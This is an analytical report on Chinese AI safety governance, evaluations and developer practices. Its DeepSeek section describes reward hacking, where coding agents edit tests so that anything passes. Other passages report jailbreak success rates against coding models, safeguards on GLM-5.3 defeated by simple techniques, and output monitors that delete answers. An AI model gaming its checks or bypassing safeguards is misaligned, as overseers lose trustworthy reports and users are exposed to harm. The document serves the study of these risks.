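WG9, the AI safety working group that TC260 announced on 20 March 2026, is partly responsible for turning the framework into tests. A group that also handled quantum computing and other new technologies previously did most of this work.

Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs WG9. The four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. No company has a seat in the leadership. Zhou is a powerful advocate for frontier research, but most of his deputies come from bodies that work mainly on cybersecurity or policing.

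At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise each other's test results. Four days later, TC260 published more conventional priorities. Concordia AI lists six: grading the security of AI applications, measuring companies' security capabilities, human-like chat services, agents, guardrails and data protection. Work on agents could well cover loss of control, but none of the six obviously covers biological misuse. Concordia AI expected fuller plans to follow.

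Companies take part by supplying people to draft the standards. GB/T 45654-2025 lists 41 drafting organisations: 23 companies, eight universities and ten state institutes or similar bodies. The companies include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, MiniMax and DeepSeek. Zhipu, Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot are not on the list, and neither is CAICT. The list doesn't show who wrote what, and a company with one employee listed may have done little more than comment on a draft.

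Companies have an interest in tests they can pass, but they also know what is practical. If a professor proposed a test that takes a month on a thousand chips, an engineer from Baidu could explain why nobody would run it before every update. The danger is that nobody involved has much reason to ask for a test that many current models would fail.

Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told 央广网 that industry associations can bring users and security firms together to write group standards, some of which may later become industry or national standards.

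### Looking for a research idea in a standard

The drafting lists show that safety researchers have direct access to the people who write the standards. Pan Xudong is one of the main drafters of GB/T 45654-2025. The Fudan self-replication papers list a first author with the same name, who is very probably the same person because Fudan is among the drafting organisations.

The standard does not reflect his best-known research, on self-replication, at least partly because TC260 had circulated a draft in May 2024, seven months before the first self-replication paper. Self-replication also would not have fit the standard's list of risks, which concerns the content of training data and answers.

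Research at Peking University, one of the drafting organisations, may also have influenced the standard. The standard requires companies to write separate rules for annotators who make a model useful and those who make it safe, and Dai and colleagues made a similar separation for Safe RLHF. But Yaodong Yang, who worked on Safe RLHF, is not among the named drafters, and anyone who manages annotators might think of the same division.

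The clause on backdoors matches the research literature most closely. If a company finds a backdoor, the State Administration for Market Regulation suggests removing it by fine-tuning the model or using "machine unlearning". Both backdoors and unlearning were research topics before they appeared in the standard, and Chinese university groups have published on both. This shows that an idea from the research literature can reach a national standard. However, unlearning is only an example of what a company might do, and no complete path from a particular Chinese paper to a clause is known.

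Research gets into the less binding documents more easily. Version 3.0 of the framework warns that people can remove the safety mechanisms of open models. Ji and colleagues studied this danger, but by 2026 the concern was too common to credit to one paper. CAICT's reports cite research directly. One describes how Peking University researchers found a harmless-looking question about paths in a tree that made DeepSeek's R1 reason endlessly. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that another, written by four people from CAICT, the industry alliance and two ministries, cites a German working paper on jailbreaks. Officials therefore hear about such findings, but they are not obliged to turn them into rules.

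### What CAICT announces and what it tests

CAICT can add a new risk to its tests without waiting for a national standard. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. The first version included questions about whether a model sought power or was hostile to humanity, but the results published in early 2025 covered only hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. All 15 models hallucinated more than 10 per cent of the time.

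Version 2.0, released on 10 February 2026, adds a frontier category that covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT also added tests for agents and for specific settings such as energy and finance.

CAICT's 2025 evaluation of 15 open-source coding models is the best evidence of what it can do. Nine of the models came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two high-risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could cause real harm without changes. Concordia AI reports that the models refused less than 40 per cent of the time when testers used advanced jailbreaks.

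These serious findings about well-known products are useful because the filing test offers nothing comparable. But CAICT anonymises most of its results, so a hospital choosing between Qwen and GLM usually learns only that some models are risky, and the developer of the worst model faces little public pressure. Anonymity may be why companies agree to take part, since they can learn privately that a model is weak and fix it.

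Taking part is also voluntary. For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register, planned the tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish the results. A certificate helps a company sell its product, so firms that expect to do well have more reason to apply.

The tests announced for this round covered only some of the risks in version 2.0. They included safety tests of coding models, AI smartphones and platforms for developing models. ChinAI's selection of the tests also includes one of how autonomously AI can write code, which is relevant to loss of control, but no direct test for deception or help with biological weapons. The first results of 2026 were about agents that run on a user's own device. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse malicious tasks. In the spring, Concordia AI thought it was unclear when CAICT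 would test the full range of frontier risks and publish the results.

CAICT may need time, since a good test for deception is much harder to build than a list of forbidden questions, but its priorities probably matter too. In its November 2025 report, CAICT observes that foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT and Ant Group jointly tested R1 and reported that 6 per cent of its reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which they called a "new type of content security risk".

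### The industry alliance's pledges

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an association of companies and institutes with close links to CAICT, helps bring companies into these tests. It also organises voluntary pledges, much like the international ones made at the 2024 Seoul summit. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed its AI safety commitments. DeepSeek did not sign the July 2025 reissue.

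DeepSeek's absence is only weak evidence that it had lost interest in safety. It had helped to draft GB/T 45654-2025, which came out that April and has far more influence than the pledge over what a company must do before launching a chatbot. DeepSeek may have objected to something in the pledge's new text, or may simply not have got round to signing. But its absence does show that the pledge placed little obligation on companies, since they could leave without giving a reason.

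In early February 2026, 13 companies signed a separate AIIA pledge on the safety of AI agents. The pledge was timely because the industry ministry issued its first warning about OpenClaw on 5 February. The alliance then began testing the security of cloud services that host OpenClaw. This testing may well do more good than another pledge, because a cloud company can fix an unsafe default setting for thousands of customers at once.

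Agent safety is also the topic most likely to become a real obligation for companies. WG9 lists it as a priority, and TC260 has drafted a guide to installing and running OpenClaw safely. A national standard on agent security is in preparation, and OhmyNews reports that China has already issued a standard for agents' identities. If the regulator made agent safety tests part of the filing process, a company would have to show how its agent acts as well as what text it produces.

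## What DeepSeek, Zhipu and other developers take from outside research

A developer can use safety research without leaving any sign of it. An engineer might read a paper and change how the company trains its next model without ever citing it. On Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz describes a large Chinese technology company that has an AI agent read American discussion of AI safety every day and write a report on it. That company knows about the risks being discussed, but it may not act on them. Better evidence of influence comes from what developers publish about their own models, and from decisions that put them at a disadvantage, such as delaying a release.

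### What DeepSeek publishes

DeepSeek published safety material with its 2025 paper in the journal *Nature*, but V3.2, released that December, apparently came with none. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim pointed out that the system card, the document describing the model, mentioned no safety tests before release. Hashim thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but he argued that a later model will be, and that a developer has to notice this before publishing the weights.

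Peer review may explain the difference. Journal referees can ask for safety results, but a company can post a report on its own website without outside approval. If peer review is the reason, academic publishing has some influence on what companies disclose, though only when they want to publish in a journal.

DeepSeek may well test more than it publishes. In *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’*, Chow cites one unnamed person familiar with the matter who said that the company had evaluated its models internally for frontier risks. This doesn't contradict Hashim, who allowed that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing the results. Without the methods and results, outsiders can't judge whether the tests were any good or whether DeepSeek changed a model because of them.

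DeepSeek has been more open about reward hacking, and Concordia AI covered its methods for reducing the problem in a newsletter of 15 October 2026. Alibaba's Qwen team also wrote about reward hacking. A coding agent that earns a reward whenever its program passes a set of tests can fix the program or edit the tests so that anything passes. If both earn the same reward, training will favour whichever is easier. A developer can lock the test files, or have a second model read the agent's actions and withhold the reward for cheating.

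Safety researchers worry that an agent that learns to fool an automated grader may also learn to fool a human supervisor. But customers also dislike agents that cheat, so DeepSeek's work on this problem is weak evidence that it would spend money on a danger that did not affect its sales.

### What Zhipu measured in GLM-5.3

Zhipu's use of outside work is easier to follow. In footnotes to *GLM-5.3*, the model card for its August 2026 release, the company explains how it ran each test. Three of the tests measure hacking ability. The card's table compares GLM-5.3 with its predecessor and with leading models that Zhipu chose from Anthropic and OpenAI.

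| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws in software | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved out of 869, with a six-hour limit | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

GLM-5.3 was about as good as its American rivals at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. It still solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.2. Zhipu built both models on the same base and credits all the improvement to post-training. It writes that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected".

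The card calls this ability "emergent", which is a slightly odd word. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Perhaps the company expected the model to get better at finding flaws and was surprised by how much better it also became at exploiting them.

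Outside researchers therefore gave Zhipu a way to notice a danger, but the same scores help sell the model. Zhipu prints them in one table with its coding results and advertises the CyberGym score as the best of any model. The card doesn't report how often GLM-5.3 refuses malicious requests or how well those refusals survive a jailbreak. A company has much more reason to publish results that attract customers than results that can only embarrass it.

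The footnotes also show that Zhipu took precautions against cheating. For the cyber tests, it removed the change history of each program's code, where an agent might have found the answer, and let the agent visit only a short list of websites. On another test, it had an AI agent inspect the solutions for unauthorised use of outside models. Zhipu did this to get accurate scores, but it is also sensible safety practice, because an evaluator who can't tell skill from cheating will misjudge what a model can do.

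### Two weeks between announcement and release

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks of further safety evaluation. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

The security partners with early access to GLM-5.3 included researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai University, the security company Qi An Xin and a Tencent security laboratory, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Academics rarely get to work with a frontier model before its weights are public. ChinaTechNews calls the work "red-teaming", but the results it describes are 2,436 flaws in 269 other software projects. Finding those flaws is useful, especially if the owners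 can fix them before criminals get the model, though it doesn't measure how easily a criminal could misuse GLM-5.3.

Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). That covers large cloud companies, which already have security teams and a lot to lose, but almost no one else. A month later, Zhipu's competitor Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that simple techniques usually got past the model's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding, but anyone with the weights and enough chips can check it.

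There is a case for fairly permissive safeguards, because defenders and attackers often ask a model for the same things. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, told Axios that it had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after the leading American models refused to help. But this argument supports giving verified defenders more freedom, which Zhipu did for two weeks. Once the weights were public, Zhipu could not tell defenders from attackers, and it acknowledged that it could not control how people would use or modify the model.

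A two-week delay is long enough to run many tests, but not to fix a serious problem and properly retest the model. The delay would be more impressive if Zhipu had announced beforehand which results would extend it.

### The promise made in Seoul

Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, along with developers from several other countries. The signatories promised to publish frontier safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. In these documents, a developer sets thresholds for severe risks and explains what it will do when a model reaches one.

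AI Frontiers reported later in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments and that compliance elsewhere was uneven. The Chinese frameworks were still missing when Labenz reported on his trip in the summer of 2026, which he considers a real failure.

The closest thing Zhipu has to a framework is the companion for open-weight models that its employees helped write, so the company has people who could write a framework of its own. To turn the companion into one, Zhipu would mainly need to commit to following the rules itself and name the tests that would put a GLM model in the red zone.

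Zhipu and MiniMax have also had to publish prospectuses to sell shares to the public. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* describes these disclosures as a new way to see how Chinese developers talk about safety. A prospectus has an advantage over a voluntary pledge because misleading investors can have legal consequences. However, the company has to warn about anything that might reduce profits, so a paragraph on harmful AI may reflect its lawyers' concerns more than how its engineers test models.

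Companies disclose test results better than frameworks, but still poorly. Concordia AI reviewed ten major Chinese companies for its July 2026 report on the state of the field and found that five had recently published a safety evaluation along with a model. Labenz, who passed on the figure, did not name the companies. He goes only as far as calling the five companies' disclosures "in the spirit" of OpenAI's and Anthropic's model cards.

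The figure doesn't show whether the five tested for severe risks, or how many would publish the results for their next model. The SemiAnalysis count of releases is a better guide to what a customer will find when looking up a particular model.

### ByteDance and Moonshot

TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (August 2026) reports that the new department has the same rank in the company as Seed, which develops ByteDance's models. Concordia AI's newsletter covered a new ByteDance safety department in October, presumably the same one.

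According to TechNode, the department mostly finds and cleans training data, generates artificial data and checks quality. It grew out of a data team set up in 2023, and its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. This background suggests a focus on content moderation more than on loss-of-control research.

The combination could still be useful, since only ByteDance can filter dangerous material out of its own training data. A senior department also has a better chance of delaying a product than a few researchers deep inside Seed. But nothing in the report indicates that Wang can stop a release, and a department that also has to supply Seed with data will be under pressure to supply more.

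In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and reinforcement learning environments. The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

If the score is the share of tasks solved, the 9.5-point fall means the share the model failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than the previous Kimi model, so people who download it will have a more capable tool than before. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores.

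Moonshot's use of filtering is the closest match between what safety researchers recommended and what a Chinese developer did. The Fudan group had proposed filtering to prevent self-replication, but a proper test was far beyond its budget. Moonshot could compare filtered and unfiltered versions of a model with around three trillion parameters, though it applied filtering to hacking instead of self-replication. Filtering was well known by 2026, so Moonshot may have got the idea from foreign research or worked it out itself.

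Moonshot most needs to publish a test in which someone tries to undo the filtering, because an attacker with the weights can fine-tune the model on the missing material. If a few hundred examples restored the lost 9.5 points, the filtering would do little more than inconvenience attackers, but other open-weight developers ought to copy it if recovery took a large dataset and a large cluster.

Moonshot aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". One weakness of this rule is that the acceptable level of capability rises whenever somebody else builds a better hacking model. Another is that it does not account for access, since an attacker whom Anthropic or OpenAI would block gains a great deal from an open model slightly less capable than theirs.

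### Who can examine a model, and when

Moonshot could try filtering because it controlled the model from the beginning, while outsiders usually get access much later. The table shows who can study a model at each stage and what they can learn.

| Stage | What someone can examine | Who has access | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether the data contain dangerous or corrupted material | The developer, plus any official or researcher it shows the data to | Moonshot's removal of cyber data |
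| Training run | When an ability or a habit such as cheating first appears | The developer | Zhipu's surprise at GLM's cyber skills |
| Unreleased model | What the model can do, with and without safeguards | The developer and those it invites | Zhipu's security partners |
| Deployed service | How the model and its filters respond to users | Any user, including regulators | Tests through a company's programming interface |
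| Released weights | What the model does without filters or after retraining | Anyone with enough chips | Evaluations by foreign governments |

At the last two stages, outsiders can test a model without the developer's approval. Lawfare reports that in 2026 the United States and Britain jointly evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it roughly equal to American frontier models from about six months earlier. Moonshot could not prevent the evaluation or edit its conclusion. A company's own testers, even honest ones, by contrast work for managers who want to release the model.

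Safety tests of the same model can give different results depending on whether they include the company's filters. Labenz noticed that some Chinese chat apps begin to answer a sensitive question, then delete the answer and refuse. The model generates the answer, and a separate monitor removes it. Someone testing the app would record a refusal, while someone testing the downloaded weights would record a harmful answer. A test through a programming interface might give either result, and outsiders can't always tell which filters the company uses there. For an open-weight model, the result without filters matters more.

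The main objection to relying on outside testing is that it comes too late, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations did. Only Zhipu could have seen GLM-5.3's hacking ability rising during training and paused to decide what to do about it. Outsiders' results can still influence the next model, which matters because companies release one every few months. But the public bears the risk of each model while the company learns how to make the next one safer.

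Leaving testing to others has not stopped companies from learning to test for hacking themselves. Zhipu ran three demanding cyber tests, and Moonshot built one of its own. People who train coding models already have most of the skills these tests require. The objection that companies will never learn to do their own testing is more serious for biological and chemical weapons, on which Zhipu's card has no results. A company that sells coding agents has no commercial reason to employ a virologist, so it probably does need outside experts for these tests, and they would need to see the model before release.

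Outside researchers with access to an unreleased model could test it independently while there is still a chance to prevent harm. Zhipu has already shown that it can give university researchers such access. It could invite the same people at Tsinghua to spend two weeks trying to defeat the next model's safeguards and let them publish whatever they find. It would also have to give them a version without safeguards, or let them retrain one. The main drawback for Zhipu would be the risk of a bad result shortly before a launch.

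### Compliance, or the state's job?

Chinese companies publish little about severe risks, and people who have talked to them give different explanations. Graylin and colleagues say that developers focus on compliance, so they test for whatever the regulator asks about and little else. They add that developers already find the existing rules burdensome. This explanation fits the industry's attention to content and the absence of biological tests.

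It fits the events of late 2026 less well, because the standard for public chatbots did not require Zhipu to wait two weeks or Moonshot to weaken its model.

Moonshot may have filtered its training data in anticipation of a rule. A week before its announcement, China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. Moonshot must have prepared its data well before then, so the proposal itself can't have prompted the filtering. But officials had been talking with large technology companies since at least the summer about limiting foreign access to China's best models, so Moonshot could have guessed what was coming. Zhipu's delay is harder to explain as compliance, although the publicity surely didn't hurt its standing with customers in the security industry.

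Labenz guesses instead that companies and officials have settled on a division of labour in which the state sets standards, and a company that published its own would be overstepping. This would explain the missing Seoul frameworks without assuming that developers don't care, but not why Zhipu signed a public promise to write one. It is also a poor excuse for keeping test results private, because a company can report how often its model helps an attacker without proposing a limit.

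Capability may explain the timing better than either account. Labenz compares Chinese start-ups' attitude to Meta's when it released its early Llama models. A developer a year behind the leaders can reason that if models this capable were going to cause a disaster, they would have done so already. That argument stops working as the gap closes. He also had the impression that large, established companies cared more about safety than start-ups did, because they have more to lose. Yet the two most visible precautions of 2026 came from Zhipu and Moonshot, younger companies whose models are close to the frontier in hacking.

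If Labenz is right about the division of labour, it offers little protection against a criminal group that runs an open-weight model on computers rented abroad. The state mainly regulates services offered to the public. Several people told him that this was reasonable, since a disturbed individual can't run a model with trillions of parameters on a laptop. He also thinks officials believe they could suppress a dangerous model inside China by putting pressure on cloud companies. Officials may therefore see little need to set the standard for open weights that some companies might be waiting for. The draft export controls may be a first step towards one, but they were still open for public comment when Moonshot set 4 November as the deadline for publishing its weights.

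## Researchers who moved between universities, state laboratories and companies

A company can also learn about safety by hiring someone who has studied it. That person knows things that papers leave out, such as which tests waste time, and can answer colleagues' questions. But the company decides what they work on next, and people who are good at alignment tend to be good at making models more capable too. Hiring could therefore bring safety methods into companies or take people away from safety research. Researchers' professional pages show some of these careers, but far too few to determine which happens more often.

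### From Tsinghua to Alibaba's Qwen team

Chujie Zheng has worked on safety at a university and on a leading model at a company. According to his professional page, *Chujie Zheng 郑楚杰*, he began a doctorate at Tsinghua under Minlie Huang in 2020, interned at Baidu in 2022 and at the start-up 01.AI in 2024, and joined Alibaba's Qwen team that October, before finishing the doctorate.

Safety was one of several subjects he studied at Tsinghua. In January 2024 he and his colleagues released a paper proposing a way to optimise safety prompts, standing instructions that tell a chatbot how to avoid causing harm. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, accepted the paper. In April 2024 they released a method for speeding up alignment. He had also worked on chatbots that give emotional support and on bias in how language models answer multiple-choice questions.

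At 01.AI, Chujie Zheng helped build Yi-Lightning, which ranked sixth on a public chatbot leaderboard in October 2024. At Alibaba, he described his main work as improving Qwen's reasoning through large-scale reinforcement learning. According to his entry in an online database of computer scientists, his 2025 papers include the Qwen3 technical report and several papers on reasoning, but also one on making reasoning models more factually reliable.

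Safety was no longer one of his main subjects, though some of his new work is close to alignment. He helped build ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the mistakes in mathematical reasoning, and reward models that judge the reasoning as well as the final answer. Someone supervising a model they don't fully trust would want such a tool, because it can catch a right answer reached by bad reasoning. Alibaba had an obvious use for it in mathematics, whatever its views on safety. DeepSeek likewise had an obvious use for the work in its paper on reward models.

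It is unclear whether Alibaba uses Zheng's work on safety prompts. Its researchers could have read the paper without the company hiring him. Zheng also reports more than 130,000 downloads of models connected with the alignment method, so that work reached many people who had never met him.

### Two executives who moved to state laboratories

Zhou Bowen worked for companies before moving to a university and then a state laboratory. Tsinghua University's profile *Bowen Zhou* lists jobs at IBM from 2003 to 2017 and at JD.com until November 2021. He founded Frontis.ai in December 2021. Tsinghua made him a tenured professor in 2022, and he became director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory in April 2024.

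Little of Bowen Zhou's earlier work was about safety. At IBM he worked on how computers represent and summarise text. According to his profile on the website of his research group, TsinghuaC3I, he anticipated some ideas behind the Transformer, the design used in most of today's language models. At JD.com he was responsible for the profits and losses of a division with thousands of scientists and engineers, according to Tsinghua University. He has said he had been thinking about artificial general intelligence since 2016, but Logogram notes that he began to engage publicly with safety more recently. He presented the 45-degree law about three months after taking over the laboratory, so the post may have given him a reason to speak about safety, or more freedom to do so.

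Zhou continued capability research after he took up safety. The 2026 papers from TsinghuaC3I include work on olympiad mathematics and on making models run faster. One describes training a model called Frontis-MA1 "towards Recursive Self-Improvement in Machine Learning Engineering". The model's name suggests that Zhou's company took part. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework treats AI systems that develop AI without adequate human control as a severe risk, so Zhou's university group appears to be building an ability that his laboratory tests for. This can be defended, because people who build such a system learn how it goes wrong, but a company with a similar project would hardly see a warning from the laboratory as a reason to stop.

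Zhou may also have helped to bring methods from industry into safety research. Logogram finds that the training of SafeWork-R1, the laboratory's attempt at a safer model, does not obviously differ fundamentally from how frontier models are usually trained. This is a fair criticism of a project that promises safety by design, but the similarity could be an advantage if the laboratory wants companies to copy the method, because their engineers would already know most of the steps.

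Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, has directed Zhejiang Lab since July 2023. The provincial government set up the lab in 2017, and it focuses on intelligent computing. According to Concordia AI, Wang signed a 2024 declaration that urged countries to cooperate on AI safety risks, and he argues that people should discuss AI development within a risk framework. In February 2026 the United Nations General Assembly approved his appointment to its scientific panel on AI.

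However, Concordia AI describes him as oriented towards applications, building countries' AI capacity, and governance institutions. Safety research was not his job at Alibaba and does not seem to be his job at Zhejiang Lab. His career, like Zhou's, suggests that state laboratories want leaders who have run large organisations. Both men were leaving companies, so neither took safety methods into one.

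### Researchers who joined the Shanghai AI Laboratory

Some of the laboratory's researchers work mainly on safety. Chao Yang finished a doctorate in computer science at Tsinghua in 2022, then studied the vulnerabilities of large models and defences against attack as a postdoctoral fellow. He says in *Chao Yang* that he now leads a group at the laboratory on model safety and decision-making. Chaochao Lu studied machine learning at Cambridge and was leading the laboratory's Safe AI work by April 2025, according to *Chaochao LU* (2025), a profile from SCAI, a Singaporean AI conference. Laboratories like this one are among the few large employers in China for graduates who want to work on safety full-time.

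Personal connections probably help with recruitment. Lu took an earlier degree at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, in the Multimedia Laboratory headed by Tang Xiaoou, who founded SenseTime. Jing Shao, who studies the safety and robustness of models at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, writes in *Amanda Shao* of working closely with the same group during doctoral study. SenseTime was one of the Shanghai laboratory's founding partners.

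Xia Hu was a full professor at Rice University in Texas, where he directed the data science centre. An earlier biography, reproduced in Coursalytics' *Xia Hu*, describes his research on interpretable machine learning, with funding from the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He is now an assistant director and leading scientist at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to a January 2026 lecture notice from Hefei University of Technology.

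The lecture was mainly about efficiency. Hu proposed extending the length of text a model can handle at least eightfold by storing less exact information about the position of distant words. He also proposed storing the model's intermediate results for earlier text in 2 bits each, which used an eighth of the memory and made the model run 3.5 times as fast. Only the part on reducing false statements by healthcare chatbots came close to safety research, and his earlier work on interpretability was closer. But one lecture is weak evidence of how he spends his time as an assistant director, and using less memory would also help safety researchers who have only one server.

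Researchers also leave the laboratory. Xiaowei Hu, a former research scientist there, became a professor at South China University of Technology in 2025, according to the university's *HU Xiaowei*. He works on computer vision and medical AI, so his move shows that researchers can return to universities but doesn't involve safety research.

### Two jobs at once, and internships

Many researchers work for more than one institution at once. Shao works at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, supervises doctoral students at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and helps to lead a laboratory at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Zhou has a university chair, a state laboratory and a company. Yan Teng, who works on safety and alignment at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, advertises openings for permanent staff, interns and joint doctoral students (Teng, in *TENG Yan*).

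In a joint doctorate, the university awards the degree, and the laboratory typically provides a second supervisor and access to its computers. This arrangement suits safety research particularly well because most university groups are short of compute.

Some of the resulting work is clearly about safety. Xuhao Hu, who has written several papers with Shao, lists a test of whether AI agents notice hazards during household tasks and a study of how fine-tuning can make models dishonest. He also contributed to the reward models for SafeWork-R1.

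Interns at a safety centre may work on other subjects. Xuhong Wang joined the laboratory's Safety and Trustworthy AI Center in October 2024. In June 2025 a major computer vision conference accepted a paper by an intern he had supervised. Wang says in *Xuhong Wang* that the work set a new record for retrieving information from images and text, and that it could help a robot search its memory of 500,000 video frames. This is capability research, so counting all the centre's interns as safety researchers would overestimate the size of the field.

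Interns at companies have even less control over what they study. Zijun Liu's internship at DeepSeek led to the joint paper on reward models, and Zheng's at 01.AI led to a commercial chatbot. The company usually supplies the chips and chooses the problem, and it can often decide what the intern may publish. A safety student who needs a large model to finish a thesis may therefore end up writing about something the company wants to improve.

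### What companies look for in graduates

Chinese developers are unusually willing to hire people with little experience. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) examined vacancies at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba. These companies asked for 1.6 years of experience on average, compared with 5.5 at leading American developers. Part of the gap arises because vacancies with no stated requirement were counted as zero years. Among those that gave a figure, the Chinese average was 3.4 years, which is still much lower.

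Nearly 20 per cent of the Chinese companies' engineering vacancies were for campus recruits. ByteDance has a scheme called Top Seed for current students and recent graduates, and Liang Wenfeng has said that DeepSeek hires for ability instead of experience. The government encourages campus recruitment by urging universities to treat it as the main route into work.

Hiring new graduates from safety groups ought to help safety research reach companies, because the graduates know their group's latest methods. But a graduate in a first job rarely decides what the team works on and would find it hard to delay a release. A company that wanted safety expertise to affect its decisions would also need to hire some senior people.

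Wu and colleagues also tabulate the areas in which the six companies were hiring. The table lists coding, companion chatbots, robotics, science, cars, image and video generation, speech and wearable devices, but not safety. Wu and colleagues were studying commercial strategy, so they may not have looked for safety jobs, and an engineer hired to train coding agents may spend some time working on reward hacking. Still, we would expect a table like this if companies had few jobs specifically for safety researchers.

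Pay presumably draws people to companies, but few figures show how much. Ruibin Bai told Packer and Huang that companies pay more than universities, but gave no amounts. He also said that company projects can be much larger and sound more cutting-edge, which may matter as much as salary to a researcher who has spent four years on models with 7 billion parameters. A company also has little need to outbid other employers for a safety graduate who could not otherwise find a job in safety.

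### Where researchers end up

Most systematic data on researchers' moves track countries, not employers or research topics. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas* covers 10,969 researchers with Chinese affiliations who published at three leading machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of those with doctorates from Chinese institutions, 79 per cent now work in China. This figure covers all of machine learning, and the Atlas does not break it down by type of employer.

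Other figures show where researchers work at one moment. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the Chinese business site TMTPost, reports 3,453 AI researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2,667 at Tsinghua and 2,123 at Peking University. Tencent had 992 and Alibaba 633, together fewer than Peking University. These numbers probably come from publications, which would leave out company engineers who don't publish. They also don't show how many researchers moved between these institutions, such as from Tsinghua to Alibaba.

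Among companies, DeepSeek has the best data available on researchers' moves. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) analysed 211 researchers credited on DeepSeek papers and found that 53 had been affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences or institutions in its network. About a quarter of the 211 had at some point had an American affiliation. DeepSeek therefore draws heavily on state-funded research institutions, but the people it gets from them are not necessarily safety researchers.

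*DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, a later update by Johnston and Zegart (2026), found that 70.3 per cent of DeepSeek contributors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This figure does not measure the share of Chinese researchers who return from abroad. The study started with contributors to a Chinese company's papers, so it was bound to find many people in China. The Carnegie Endowment instead started with 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions and only ten had left for Chinese companies or universities. Xia Hu's move from Rice therefore looks like an exception among established researchers.

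### Do safety methods move with people?

The careers above offer little evidence that researchers bring safety methods to companies when they change jobs. Of these researchers, only Zheng moved from a university safety project to a major developer, and he visibly brought skill in training and grading models. There is better evidence that companies get safety methods through collaboration. Baichuan modelled part of its safety test set on Peking University's BeaverTails while working with members of the group.

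Zheng's career better fits the other claim, that companies draw safety researchers into capability work. But he had broad interests before he joined Alibaba and might have moved on from safety anyway. Universities and state laboratories also do much capability research, as Zhou's group and Wang's intern show, so a researcher can move away from safety without joining a company.

Publication lists understate how many researchers continue safety work after joining companies and how much the companies learn from them. Suppose two graduates of the same safety group join a developer. One improves the model's reasoning and is named on its technical report. The other spends a year attacking unreleased models and writing private internal reports. An outsider would see one capability researcher and one person who seemed to have left research, although the second still worked on safety and had probably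 taught the company something.

A proper test would follow every student who had published, say, two safety papers before graduating, including those who later stopped publishing. Researchers could compare what the graduates worked on two years later at companies, state laboratories and universities, and ask those who had stopped publishing about their work. Even then, students who preferred capability work from the start might be the ones who chose companies, so it would help to ask all the students about their plans before they graduated.

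## Concordia AI and the small independent sector

Very few organisations in China work on AI safety full-time outside universities, state laboratories and developers. Concordia AI is the best known of them. It tests Chinese and foreign models for severe risks, publishes the results, and brings together researchers from China and abroad. Private firms also sell safety services, but most of the demand for these services comes from the regulator's filing process.

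### What Concordia AI does

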